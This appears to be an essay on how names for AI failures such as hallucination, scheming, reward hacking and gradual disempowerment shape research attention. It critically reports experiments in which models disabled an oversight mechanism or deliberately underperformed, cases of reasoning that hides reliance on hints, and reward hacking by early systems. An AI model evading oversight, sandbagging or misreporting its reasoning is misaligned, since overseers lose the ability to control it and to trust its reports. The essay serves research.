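Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods fluently or cite articles that do not exist, which people commonly call hallucination. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) object that researchers use the word for several behaviours, including nonsense, factual errors, and content missing from the model's input or from its training data. These meanings can conflict. If a report gives the wrong year for a battle and a model's summary of it gives the right one, a test that compares the summary with the report would count a hallucination, but a test that checks facts would not.

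Their other objection, which LaCroix and colleagues also raise, is that the word implies an ability to perceive. Critics have proposed several replacements. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that some people prefer "confabulation" because it does not imply sensory experience, is more considerate of people with mental health disorders, and better signals that the model does not intend harm. An article from United Nations University says "hallucination" presents a predictable failure as a charming human quirk, and suggests terms such as "data-driven fabrication" and "factual inconsistency", which point to the data and the model's design. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, argues that "bullshit" is a better word because a chatbot produces convincing text without regard for whether it is true.

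The term "bullshit" would change what is being counted as well as the tone. Its proponents say a chatbot is bullshitting even when what it says is true, so every answer is an instance. A benchmark can measure how often a model hallucinates, in any sense of the word, but the rate of bullshit in this sense would always be 100 percent. The term draws attention to how the system works, but it doesn't give developers a number they could try to reduce.

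The main defence of "hallucination" is that people already understand it. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?*, which covers an exchange of letters about medical uses of the word, cites the radiologist Rajesh Bhayana's view that academics and the public now commonly take it to mean the nonsensical text that language models sometimes produce. This defence is reasonable, since words can lose their old associations, as "mouse" has in computing. But the meaning Bhayana gives leaves out some of the worst cases, such as references to articles that do not exist, which mislead people because they make sense. Thornton, one of the letter writers, uses "confabulation" for such invented but usually logical statements.

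A second defence is that the replacements have the same fault. *Confabulation* describes both psychiatric words as comparisons that make the model sound human, and reports that researchers still use them interchangeably. "Bullshit" also seems to need a speaker. Changing the word has therefore not separated the behaviours that Olteanu and colleagues want to separate. To do that, each author would need to say which behaviour they mean.

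Researchers could test the claims about readers by showing people the same false answer labelled "hallucination", "fabrication" or "factual error", then asking whether the system perceives anything, who is responsible for the mistake, and whether better data could prevent it. If "hallucination" made people blame the company less, that would strongly support the argument in Scientific American. If the answers did not differ between labels, the complaint about public understanding would be much weaker. Finding out how many behaviours researchers call "hallucination" would instead take a review of papers, like the one Ye and colleagues did for sycophancy.

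### The dispute over "scheming"

Critics of the term "scheming" make a more serious charge, that researchers may be seeing something that is not there. The term refers to AI systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want, much as Cotra's Schemers did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the evidence for scheming with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

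Attempts to teach apes sign language began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned over 1,000. Summerfield and colleagues think four things misled the field: excitement about an astonishing hypothesis, researchers who raised the animals like children and badly wanted to be right, a reliance on anecdotes without control conditions, and the lack of a theory of what would count as language. An observer who already believes that an ape is using language will take "water bird" for a new compound noun, while someone less convinced might see two signs in a row, one for the water and one for the bird.

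The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language. He recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers, analysed them statistically, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with almost no grammar. Terrace's less exciting explanation was that apes sign more or less at random until they get a treat, which Summerfield and colleagues liken to reward hacking. The names "language" and "reward hacking" stand for two theories of the same behaviour, and only a change of method could decide between them.

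Some of the AI evidence has a similar weakness. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve that goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The model then found information that its developers had a contrary goal and that it could get round them by, for example, disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes did this, and the researchers called it in-context scheming. A less alarming reading is that the models were following emphatic instructions. In another experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did. That shows the model can underperform deliberately, but not that it is inclined to do so unprompted, a distinction that Summerfield and colleagues emphasise.

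"Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming" defends the word "scheming" on the grounds that the text models write while working through a problem generally makes it very clear that they understand they are scheming. This is better evidence than the chimpanzee Nim could give, since he never explained his plans. But it depends on the text faithfully reporting why the model acted, which other researchers dispute. In one study, a hint often made models change their answers, but they mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30 percent of cases.

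Critics of scheming research make the best arguments for studying scheming. Summerfield and colleagues accept that training with a badly specified reward can produce unwanted goals, that models are trained on text about every sort of human deception, and that models already set intermediate goals that nobody asked for. They want stricter methods because they think the risk deserves to be taken seriously. They wrote in 2025 about models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their argument does not settle whether current or later systems scheme.

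Much of this dispute can be tested, mostly by experiments on models. Running the transport scenario with and without the instruction that nothing else matters would show how much of the behaviour comes from the prompt. To test the effect of the word "scheming", raters could read the same transcripts with or without it as a heading and judge how dangerous the model is. The transcripts should include ordinary runs where the model had no conflict of goals. If raters found scheming in those as well, the word would be biasing AI researchers as hope biased Nim's trainers.

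Neither test would show whether a model that hides its actions has a goal in the sense that "scheming" implies, because that depends partly on what people agree to call a goal. Nor could either test predict how much an overstated claim would harm the field. Funding for ape-language research collapsed when Terrace published his negative results. The collapse happened because he had better data, whatever the behaviour was called, but it suggests that a name that implies more than the evidence supports can endanger the research it helped to attract.

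## Whether failures without a name are neglected

Critics of the word "scheming" worry that a strong name can bring too much attention to weak evidence. The opposite worry is that a failure without a name gets less research than it deserves. This is hard to check by listing unnamed failures and seeing how much research each one received, because people mostly find old unnamed failures by looking for early cases of something that now has a name. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic, for example, is easy to find today because it looks like reward hacking.

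### Counting only what somebody later named

Studying failures that now have names can't show how often unnamed failures are neglected, because it leaves out the failures that still have no name. Suppose AI systems had 100 recurring failures in 2015, none of them named, and researchers had named 20 by 2025. A historian reads the old literature on those 20, finds that 10 got too little work before they had names, and concludes that researchers neglect half of all unnamed failures. She can't list the other 80. If engineers were quietly fixing 60 of them in 2015 and nobody was working on the remaining 20, the true rate of neglect was (10 + 20) ÷ 100, or 30 percent. If engineers were fixing 20 and nobody was working on 60, the rate was 70 percent, but the historian would have the same evidence.

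The 20 are probably not typical of the 100 either. People tend to name failures that have become common or harmful, or that make good stories, so a historian mostly sees failures that turned out to matter. Early work on them looks inadequate in hindsight, but it may have been proportionate at the time. For example, the simulated bicycle that rode in circles in 1998 may have received about as much attention as it deserved.

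### Ninety stories from digital evolution

The best direct evidence about unnamed failures is the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who gathered 90 anecdotes through digital evolution mailing lists. The anecdotes they published came from the work of more than 50 researchers. Most results of this kind had not appeared in print before.

The paper gives three main reasons why surprising results go unreported. Surprise is personal, and many scientists think it has no place in a research paper. The odd result usually had nothing to do with the question under study, or interfered with it, so the researcher fixed the bug and carried on. By convention, papers also report only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often enforce this.

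This is good evidence that researchers fail to report odd behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about names, because the lack of a name is not among the reasons, and all the reasons apply equally to named failures. An engineer who catches a program "reward hacking" still wants a program that works and writes up the version that did. A name might make the episode easier to mention, but the collection has no comparison that would show this. The call also drew stories only from people who remembered one and thought it worth telling. Nobody knows how many such events there were, so the 90 submissions cannot show what share goes unreported. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often they are surprised, which would help estimate the total.

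Two of the stories are more relevant to names. In one, Carole Knibbe was using a simulation called Aevol to study how genes become arranged, and her doctoral project seemed to be failing. The only clear result was that the size of the simulated genomes depended on the mutation rate, which she thought trivial. She mentioned it in a corridor to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret, who told her that the effect on the non-coding part of the genome was a scoop. The model had reproduced Drake's rule, which states that the size of microbial genomes scales with the inverse of their mutation rate, although nobody had designed it to. No model had predicted this for the non-coding part, and the conversation led to a new line of research.

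In the other story, which also concerns Aevol, researchers increased the fitness penalty for carrying a gene that helped an organism's neighbours. Most populations soon lost the gene, but a few kept it every time the experiment was repeated. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, found that the surviving genes shared DNA with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation could hardly remove one without damaging the other. He had not heard of overlapping genes and thought the result was an uninteresting artefact. At a laboratory meeting, his colleagues told him that such genes exist in nature and that biologists do not fully understand how selection acts on them.

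In both cases, someone was about to dismiss a result, but it became research after a colleague connected it with a phenomenon that biologists already recognised. This is close to what we would expect if failures without a name are neglected. But the colleagues supplied more than a word, since they also knew which part of the result nobody had explained. Neither result was a failure of the system, so the cases show how easily people dismiss results they cannot connect to something familiar, but are weak evidence about faults that cause harm.

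The same collection describes two similar failures, only one of which has a name. In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, the programs kept growing until the search became very slow, and most of the added code did nothing. Researchers called this bloat and worked out why it happens. If a program has only 10 working lines, a random change to one line always hits working code, but if it also has 90 useless lines, the change hits working code one time in ten. Bloated programs therefore have more offspring that still work. In another experiment, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, and it fell to zero because most mutations do harm in the short run. Lehman and colleagues give this behaviour no name, but researchers published it and found that it disappears when selection does not force short-term improvement.

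### Circles that earn nothing

Researchers can also study a failure thoroughly under a heading that does not mention it. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent, which rode in circles for reward, is an example. The standard remedy in research on reward shaping is to give every position a fixed score and reward only the change in score at each step. Suppose the score is minus the distance to the goal in metres. An agent that starts 100 metres away, rides to 60 metres and returns collects

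[−60 − (−100)] + [−100 − (−60)] = 40 − 40 = 0.

The same thing happens on any loop. Each score along the way is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last score minus the first, which is zero on a loop. If the agent values later rewards less than earlier ones, the bonus needs a small correction, but the principle is the same.

This is a general answer to one kind of reward hacking, though it does not use the term. It protects the designer against badly chosen bonuses but not against a badly chosen main objective, and it would not have stopped Eurisko's heuristic from altering its own records. Still, someone who searched only for "reward hacking" would miss it, and might conclude that nobody had dealt with such problems before 2016.

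### Peaking and double descent

Machine learning also has a phenomenon that had a name for years and got little notice until it acquired another. A model can get worse when it has more examples to learn from. Take a linear model that weighs N features of each case, learns from n examples, and chooses the smallest weights that fit them best. If the features are independent and normally distributed, noise in the examples adds, on average, this much to its squared error on new cases:

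σ² × N ÷ (n − N − 1) when n is greater than N + 1, and σ² × n ÷ (N − n − 1) when n is less than N − 1,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 1 and 100 features, the formula gives the following.

| Training examples | Average error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |

Going from 50 examples to 90 makes the noise error almost ten times worse. When there are about as many examples as features, only one set of weights fits every example exactly, noise included, and those weights may be enormous. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the model can use one with small weights. With many more examples, the noise averages out. The table covers only the error due to noise, and a model with 50 examples also misses part of the real pattern.

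The same peak appears when the data stay fixed and the number of features grows. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the phenomenon to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues demonstrated it on artificial data. Opper and colleagues published the first theory for particular settings in 1990, and in 2000 Robert Duin showed the peak on real data as the number of features grew. According to *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), the older literature called aspects of it "peaking", and by 2016 the word had appeared in a paper's title.

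In a 2019 paper, Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues gave the name "double descent" to the curve in which error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. *A U-turn on Double Descent* traces the phenomenon's popularity to that paper. Belkin's group wrote that earlier researchers had overlooked the phenomenon, and Loog and colleagues disagreed in a letter to the journal.

The earlier name, "peaking", did not attract wide attention to the phenomenon, which suggests that a name alone is not enough. The new name, "double descent", also does not fully explain the interest that followed. As Loog and colleagues acknowledge, the 2019 paper went significantly beyond the earlier findings for simple models, since it also showed the curve in two-layer neural networks and in random forests, which combine many decision trees. By then, many researchers were training neural networks with far more parameters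 than examples, so they were already working beyond the peak.

The older name was also ambiguous. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) and *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) both warn against confusing peaking as the amount of data varies with peaking as the number of features varies. The new name soon became ambiguous too. Researchers first used it for peaking with the number of features, then extended it to the amount of data, and now distinguish sample-wise, model-wise and epoch-wise double descent. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) notes that some call the peak the jamming peak, after a similar effect in statistical physics. It also says that its own title fits loosely, because the error mostly does not fall before the first of its two peaks.

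Peaking was probably not neglected. Physicists and pattern-recognition researchers worked on it for thirty years and found ways around it. The 1989 paper already showed that some form of regularisation, which discourages extreme weights, helps, and later experiments suggested that some kinds of model may not have the peak. Because their models were small and the remedy was easy to apply, researchers may have given the problem roughly the attention it deserved.

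### Many names for a slow loss of control

The most important comparison for AI safety concerns a failure of whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their labour. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and labour has received around 60 percent of national output for over a century. If AI systems do the work better, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that do not. Consumers stop receiving wages, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens. This could happen even if no AI system rebels and each does exactly what its owner asked.

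People had described versions of this failure years before 2025, under several names but no common one. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expected machine learning to make society much better at pursuing goals that it can measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. In one of his examples, police reduce reported crime by hiding information and suppressing complaints. He called the result "going out with a whimper" and remarked that none of his concerns were novel. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Nick Bostrom, by Critch and Stuart Russell, and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

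| Year | Who | Label | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom | A "whimper" | Evolutionary development erodes human potential or core values |
| 2019 | Christiano | "Going out with a whimper" | Powerful systems pursue what people can measure |
| 2021 | Critch | Robust agent-agnostic process | A process such as an economy carries on whoever fills its roles |
| 2023 | Critch and Russell | Production web | Automated companies trade with one another and have no reason to protect people |
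| 2024 | Kasirzadeh | Accumulative risk hypothesis | Small harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse |
| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people and drift away from their interests |

The failure went unnamed for 23 years if Bostrom's account describes it, and for about six if the count starts with Christiano's. Whether any of the earlier accounts describe the same failure as the 2025 argument is arguable. In Christiano's, a police force that hides complaints is cheating on a measure, which is close to reward hacking on the scale of a society. By contrast, a government that no longer needs taxpayers may ignore them even if its measures are perfect. Kasirzadeh's account ends in a collapse after a triggering event, which the 2025 argument does not require.

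Christiano's version still drew attention in the meantime. Of the 82 posts with the highest reader scores among those listed on his post's web page as linking to it, 69 date from before 2025, though the 82 include some that appeared on two forums. The busiest year was 2022, with 22 posts. The number rose from 2 in 2024 to 10 in 2025, when the new name arrived, but only two of those ten have it in their titles. Links are a crude measure, because the second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and some of the linking posts are reading lists or fundraising appeals. Still, they show that a slow failure could be discussed regularly without a settled name.

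Critch's term did less well, although he proposed it partly to direct research towards such processes. His post of 31 March 2021 has 64 comments, according to his forum profile, and Oregon State University's AI alignment reading group chose it for discussion. But *Gradual Disempowerment* cites three other works by Critch and not this one. David Krueger, who wrote one of those three with him, is a co-author of the 2025 paper, so the ideas may have spread through people more than through the term. The acronym may also have been unlikely to catch on because it needs a paragraph of explanation.

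The name "gradual disempowerment" did catch on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticised a "new class" of scenarios under that name and included both Kasirzadeh's account and the 2025 paper in that class. The shared name brought in earlier work, as the retrieval theory predicts, but it also made an old idea look recent. This uptake does not show that more people are studying the failure than would have without the name.

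In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had been trying to make a version of the gradual disempowerment argument for a while, with little success. He welcomed a long, careful argument by six people under the heading "We Finally Have a Good Paper", so his account is not clear evidence that the name made the difference.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a self-described subjective account by a co-author of the paper, offers a different explanation for the earlier lack of engagement. It describes how people who propose a solution place the hard part in whichever component they are not analysing. The paper warns of something similar. If the state redistributes AI profits to protect people from the economy, people come to depend on the state, and somebody then has to keep the state on their side. A name would not stop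 the habit of moving the hard part elsewhere. Indifference alone does not show neglect either. The essay's author observed in a reply to a commenter that, as a baseline, most people ignore most arguments most of the time.

### Named or not, studied or not

The cases can be sorted by whether the failure had a settled name at the time and whether people were working on it.

| | People studied it | People hardly studied it |
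|---|---|---|
| It had a settled name | Bloat; sycophancy from 2024; double descent after 2019 | Sycophancy in 2021; wrong goals learned from sound objectives, in experiments before 2021 |
| It had no settled name | Circling for reward in 1998; evolution that turns off its own mutations; slow loss of control before 2025, mostly in essays | Most of the stories from digital evolution before 2018 |

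The table has entries in the top right and bottom left, which would both be empty if names decided what researchers study. The failures in the bottom left count more against the claim that unnamed failures are neglected, because researchers studied them without a settled name. Those in the top right matter more for the claim that naming a failure leads to research, because research on them was delayed even though they had names.

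The table can't be used to estimate a rate, because it includes only cases that somebody wrote about. This should affect the bottom right most, since a failure with neither a name nor any research leaves almost no record. The stories there are available only because Lehman's group asked for them. Several entries could also be placed differently. Peaking before 2019 is missing because it would belong on the left for a physicist who knew the literature and on the right for a deep-learning researcher who had never heard of it.

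### Other reasons for neglect

A failure may go unstudied because nobody can measure it. Kulveit and colleagues say that many social systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people. They suggest indirect measures, such as AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow their own laws. All of these are harder to use than a test that asks a chatbot whether it is sure. The failure they describe has had both a name and an audience since 2025, so it is a useful test of whether measurement is the obstacle. If work on it consists mainly of essays until someone produces usable measurements, then it was.

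Other failures, such as exploiting a training reward, are hard for outsiders to see. Some may appear only after long use. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, lists 22 failures that he noticed in more than 660 hours of work with Anthropic's Claude, mainly on lawsuits. In one, which he calls Prior Decay, instructions from early in a long collaboration gradually lose their effect. He argues that a short test would never reveal it.

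This is weak evidence, since it rests on one person's work with one model, which also helped him write the list. Beyer compared his original 19 patterns with the categories in two frameworks, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one from Microsoft, and found that three had no category of their own in either. But one of the three is arithmetical error, which researchers have tested for years with benchmarks such as GSM8K. A failure can be missing from such frameworks and still be studied extensively. The same could be true of Prior Decay, since Beyer compared it only with the two frameworks and not with the research literature.

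He attributes the gap to institutions writing taxonomies for engineers and risk managers rather than ordinary users, to their methods favouring short, bounded tasks, to the difficulty of publishing or funding research on everyday interaction, and to how few researchers spend hundreds of hours on real work with a single system. If he is right, each of these conditions would hold back both research on a failure and the naming of it, and coining a name would not remove them.

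Companies also have their own reasons to work on some failures and not others. If a model deletes a customer's files, its maker loses money whatever the fault is called. Companies have less reason to fix flattery, which may please users, as it did with the GPT-4o update. A company that sells systems to replace workers has even less reason to pay for research on whether those workers should be replaced. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits.

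We can distinguish these explanations by asking what a name would change. A name does not make a failure measurable or give outsiders access to a company's training logs. It may help where the obstacle is a company's incentives, because customers, journalists and legislators can use it in their complaints. The history of sycophancy fits this fairly well. The word did not stop OpenAI from releasing the update, but people could use it in the complaints and bills that followed.

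### Where unnamed cases disappear

Incident databases should be a good place to find unnamed failures, since they collect reports whether or not anyone has a theory about what went wrong. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that people need common terms to observe, document, report and learn from AI failures. The claim is too strong for observing, because Lenat's group saw what H59 was doing without a term for it. It is more convincing for learning from reports, which requires people to recognise when two reports describe the same thing.

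People may file reports that fit no category under "other" or leave them unfiled, but they can also stretch an existing category to include them, which is harder to detect. Beyer says that the NIST and Microsoft frameworks both put six different failures under confabulation or hallucination, including citations that become less accurate as a text gets longer and models that confirm their work when asked to check it. Whether or not his six are the right ones, people will file new failures under a category this broad with no sign that they are new. The number of reports under "other" is therefore a poor estimate of how many unnamed failures a database contains.

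Outsiders seldom know the technical cause of an incident, so the people who classify reports in the AI Incident Database have had to infer likely causes from what the system was for and how it seems to have worked. A later reader can reclassify a report under a name that did not exist when it arrived, but only if the database has kept the full report and not just the category.

Literature reviews miss work on unnamed failures when they search by keyword. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from influential papers added 117. The review kept 383 of these, about 14 percent. One of its criteria excluded papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI. That criterion would normally exclude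 a paper about evolved creatures that fall over instead of walking, even if the paper revealed a lot about faulty objectives.

A review's search words can also affect which problems look neglected. Of the eight kinds of risk that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh distinguish, the most frequent was noise and outliers in data, and the least frequent was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction. This may not mean that undesirable behaviour is neglected. Statisticians have long called methods that tolerate noise "robust", so one of the three search words was almost bound to bring in papers on noise, and none was so well suited to papers on misbehaving systems. The review's stated scope also excludes online forums and most preprints, so it could not have counted Christiano's and Critch's posts.

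A longer keyword list reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. They searched 102,329 conference papers for these keywords, used a language model to screen the matches, and kept 6,442. The model could remove papers that used a keyword by accident, but it was never given papers that used none. Because the keywords came from surveys, papers about a failure too new or obscure to appear in those surveys were unlikely to be included.

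Roytburg and Miller's results also suggest how a failure can seem neglected to one group while another works on it. In their network of authors, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. They note that both groups worry about opaque models, but safety researchers call their work on the problem interpretability and ethics researchers call theirs transparency. A safety researcher who knows only the term interpretability could underestimate how much work exists. Because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by vocabulary, though, some of the separation they measured may be a difference in words.

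### A study that could settle it

A better study would start from what systems do and consult the literature afterwards. *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions* (2026) provides part of the method. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots. That model and GPT-5.4 repeatedly refined the labelling rules under human supervision, and the two agreed closely. Their agreement is less reassuring than usual because both were presumably trained on much of the same research, so they could recognise the same named failures and overlook the same unnamed ones.

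Two teams could instead read the same logs separately and describe every recurring failure in plain words, without a list of known terms. At least one team should include people from outside AI research. The overlap between their lists then gives an estimate of how many failures both have missed:

total number of failures ≈ (number found by team A × number found by team B) ÷ number found by both.

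If one team finds 30 failures, the other finds 24 and they have 18 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together they have found 36, so about four remain. A historian working from named failures cannot estimate how many remain unfound in this way. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to spot. If some are easier to spot, both teams will find those, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

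To test whether unnamed failures are neglected, researchers could ask people who do not know which failures have established names to rate how often each failure occurs, how much harm it does and how easy it is to test. They could then match each named failure with an unnamed one that has similar ratings, and compare how much work has been done on each.

Papers on each failure must be counted without relying on keywords. A random sample would do this but would have to be very large. If one paper in a thousand dealt with a particular failure, Roytburg and Miller's original collection would contain about 102 such papers, and a sample of 5,000 would contain about five. It would be more practical to have a language model compare every abstract with a plain description of the failure, and to have people check a sample of both the papers it accepted and those it rejected. If the unnamed failures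 turned out to have been studied as much as their named counterparts, the claim that they are neglected would be hard to defend.

A shortage of research on the unnamed failures would not show that the missing names were the reason. To test this, the researchers could publish short reports on 40 of these failures, all in the same format and each with a simple test, and choose 20 at random to receive a name in the title. After three years, they would count which reports had led to further work by other teams. The sample-size formula for experiments with labels gives about 79 failures per group to reliably detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent in the share with further work. With 20 per group, the study could reliably detect a rise from 10 to 50 percent, but not a much smaller one.

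Readers would also name some of the other 20 failures themselves, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The researchers should keep those failures in their randomly assigned group, because people name what they already find important, and moving the failures would bring that bias back. They could also record how long each one went without a name.
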